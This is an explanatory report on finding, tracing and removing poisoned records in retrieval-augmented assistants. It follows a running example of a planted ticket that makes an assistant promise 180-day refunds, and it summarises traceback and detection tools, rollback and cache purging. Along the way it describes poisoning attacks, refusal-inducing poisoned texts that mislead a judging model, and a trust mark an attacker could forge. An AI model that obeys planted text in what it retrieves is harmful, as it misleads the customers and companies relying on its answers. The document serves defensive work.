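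Even a low false alarm rate affects many documents in a large store. On Natural Questions, with 2.68 million documents, CleanBase flagged 1.8 per cent of the clean ones, or about 48,000. Jin and colleagues found that removing them hardly affected answers, because other documents contained the same facts. But a company usually has only a few documents on its refund policy, and the policy, its FAQ and a staff summary could easily form a group of three.

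### Hiding delay in Milvus

A company can also store each record's state in the vector database itself and have the search skip hidden records. This avoids retrieving extra records, but the change takes time to reach the search. Xu and colleagues measured the delay in Milvus, hiding 200 records in each test setting:

| Consistency level | Typical delay (median) | Delay in the slowest 5 per cent |
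|---|---|---|
| Strong | No search returned a hidden record | — |
| Session | No search returned a hidden record | — |
| Bounded | 288–332 ms for both levels | At least 380–431 ms |
| Eventually | 288–332 ms for both levels | At least 380–431 ms |

With a time limit of one second, a 0.43-second hiding delay extends the worst-case exposure by more than 40 per cent. Searches at the Strong and Session levels could take about 0.42 seconds, so the test couldn't measure a shorter delay at those levels. The Session result may not hold for an assistant that connects separately from the pipeline.

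These figures come from one run on one machine with 200 stored records. The version tested, 2.4.15, had to rewrite a whole record to change its state, so other versions may be faster.

### Removing records by lineage

After someone finds a poisoned record, staff may need to remove related records too. A record's lineage includes its source document and version, the batch that loaded it, and the larger passage it was cut from. Staff can use these fields to revoke a whole group at once instead of rebuilding the store.

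In the test by Xu and colleagues, all three ways of choosing the group removed every planted record, but they differed in how many clean records they took with them:

| What staff revoke | Clean records lost |
|---|---|
| Everything from the same source | About 83% |
| Everything in the same batch | About 43% |
| Only the affected items | 0% |

The last row applies only if staff know every affected item. If one customer submitted a single false ticket, revoking that ticket is enough. If the customer submitted five reworded versions and staff have found only one, the other four stay searchable. A thief with an editor's password may have changed pages that nobody has checked yet, so staff should revoke everything that account has changed since the theft and restore pages as they check them. Xu and colleagues recommend revoking the narrowest group of records that the evidence supports.

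Lineage also misses copies made outside the pipeline. If an employee saves the assistant's "180 days" answer as a new document, as in the Copilot tests by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, the new record lists the employee's file as its source. An intruder with direct access to the database can also forge the lineage. The protocol assumes attackers can't change these fields, so staff shouldn't rely on them after a break-in like the one at Qdrant.

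### Tracing a wrong answer to its records

Often, the only sign of poisoning is a complaint about an answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe RAGForensics, a system that starts from the question and the wrong answer. If someone reports that the assistant promised 180 days, it works like this:

1. It runs the question again and retrieves the top five records.
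2. It asks a language model about each record separately. The model must judge whether the text tries to produce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. It sets aside every record that does, such as the 180-day ticket, and searches again without them.
4. It stops when it has found five records that don't support the reported answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested it with three attacks on three collections, using 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4 to 99.6 per cent of texts correctly and missed at most 3.2 per cent of the poisoned ones. After they removed the texts it had identified, the attacks succeeded for 0 to 12 per cent of the questions, but the system answered only 40 to 84 per cent correctly. Removing a false record doesn't supply a true one that is missing or ranks too low.

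To fix this, they had a language model write a short passage with the right answer. They marked this passage as the latest information and told the answering model to prefer marked passages. Accuracy rose to between 96 and 100 per cent. But the mark is ordinary text inside the passage, so an attacker who learned it could copy it into a ticket unless the pipeline removed it.

RAGForensics also depends on honest reports. If a customer complained that "30 days" was wrong, RAGForensics would probably flag the real policy as poisoned, because it doesn't check whether the answer is true. Staff should check the complaint against the wiki before they remove anything. A customer who is promised 180 days has no reason to complain until the company refuses the refund, perhaps months later, and the exposure to poisoning lasts until then.

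#### Later tests and alternatives

A later paper, *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), tested RAGForensics on nine attacks. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGForensics missed at most 1 per cent of the poisoned texts from the five attacks that plant a specific false answer. It missed 54 to 87 per cent from the four that make the assistant refuse to answer. Instructions in those texts also misled the model judging them.

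The paper proposes a replacement called RAGOrigin. It divides the records into groups of five, in order of similarity to the question, and asks the question again using each group alone. It continues until half of the groups tested don't produce the wrong answer. It then scores each record in those groups on how close its embedding is to the question's, how well its text helps a model predict the question, and how well it helps predict the wrong answer. Finally, it separates the high-scoring records from the low-scoring ones and treats the high-scoring ones as poisoned.

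RAGOrigin missed less than 1 per cent of poisoned texts in the main tests and wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of the clean ones it examined. Like RAGForensics, it needs someone to report the wrong answer first. It took about two seconds per report on a machine with eight graphics processors.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method for detecting poisoning before the assistant answers. TRACE looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur in several of the retrieved records. At its most sensitive setting, it detected 95 to 100 per cent of PoisonedRAG attacks in 1 to 9 seconds. RAGForensics, using the same small models, detected 85 to 99 per cent in 5 to 17 seconds.

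But honest records also repeat the same answer. At a more balanced setting, TRACE raised false alarms on 13 per cent of ordinary questions and 39 per cent of questions where at least three honest texts agreed. The second figure comes from only 17 questions, each tried with three models. TRACE would also miss a single false ticket, because it looks for repetition across records.

*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces an answer to a few characters instead of a whole record. The system logs the text given to the model for each answer. After a complaint, it regenerates the answer with different parts of that text masked until it finds the part responsible. If a customer added a sentence with a false refund period to a long, useful support thread, staff could remove only that sentence.

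### Recovering the store

If poisoned records are widespread or their lineage is unreliable, the company may have to restore an older copy of the store. Suppose the company takes a snapshot every night, an intruder changes the database on Wednesday afternoon, and staff notice on Friday. Wednesday's and Thursday's snapshots contain the changes, so staff need Tuesday's. If they can't tell when the intrusion began, it is safer to rebuild the store from the original documents, though this means embedding everything again.

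Staff must also set the watermark back to the time of the snapshot. If they restore Tuesday's records but leave the watermark at Friday, the connector will skip every page that changed in between, and old policies will come back. Staff can then compare the restored store with its sources to find pages deleted during those days. If the false text is still in a source, they have to correct it there before the next run, or the connector will load it again.

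#### Purging caches

Restoring a database doesn't correct answers that the assistant saved earlier. In *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shah (2026) changed numbers in the source documents and repeated earlier questions. A cache that compared only the questions gave wrong saved answers to 35 per cent of all queries on HotpotQA and 51.5 per cent on mtRAG, a set of longer conversations. Not all of these errors came from the changed documents, because the same cache was wrong for about 15 per cent of HotpotQA queries when Shah repeated the questions exactly and changed no documents.

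Shah's improved cache searches the store again before it reuses an answer. It reuses the answer only if the questions are similar, the chunks overlap, the document versions match, and the new chunks contain most of the important words of the saved answer. This reduced the wrong saved answers to 0 and 1.5 per cent, and the comparison with the new chunks accounted for nearly all of the reduction. But the cache then reused answers for only 0.5 and 2 per cent of queries, so it provided very little benefit. After an attack, it is simpler to empty the cache and accept slower answers while it refills.

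#### Keeping a revocation list

If staff had revoked the 180-day ticket, restoring an older snapshot would also bring it back as a trusted record. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* therefore recommends keeping a list of revoked records for as long as any copy of those records exists, and applying the list during every restore or rebuild. The team didn't test a restore.

The list must be newer than the snapshot, so it can't be stored only in the database that staff are restoring. Metaplay's *re deleting players after restoring from backups*, a guide for operators of online games, describes a similar arrangement for deleted player accounts. The operator uses the latest successful backup of the deletion log to delete the same players again. Any deletion made after that backup would still be lost, so the log must be backed up more often than the data.

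Half of the data protection authorities in a European review reported that organisations lacked clear procedures for deleting personal data from backups, according to VinciWorks' *Why Europe’s regulators are turning up the heat*. In some cases, restoring a system had brought deleted data back.

A revocation list for a knowledge base also has to match records that the pipeline has loaded again. A rebuild may give the 180-day ticket a new record number, so the list should identify the ticket by its source-system ID and version. Including the version lets the company block a tampered wiki page without also blocking the corrected one. A reworded ticket would not match the list, so the checker would have to assess it as a new record.
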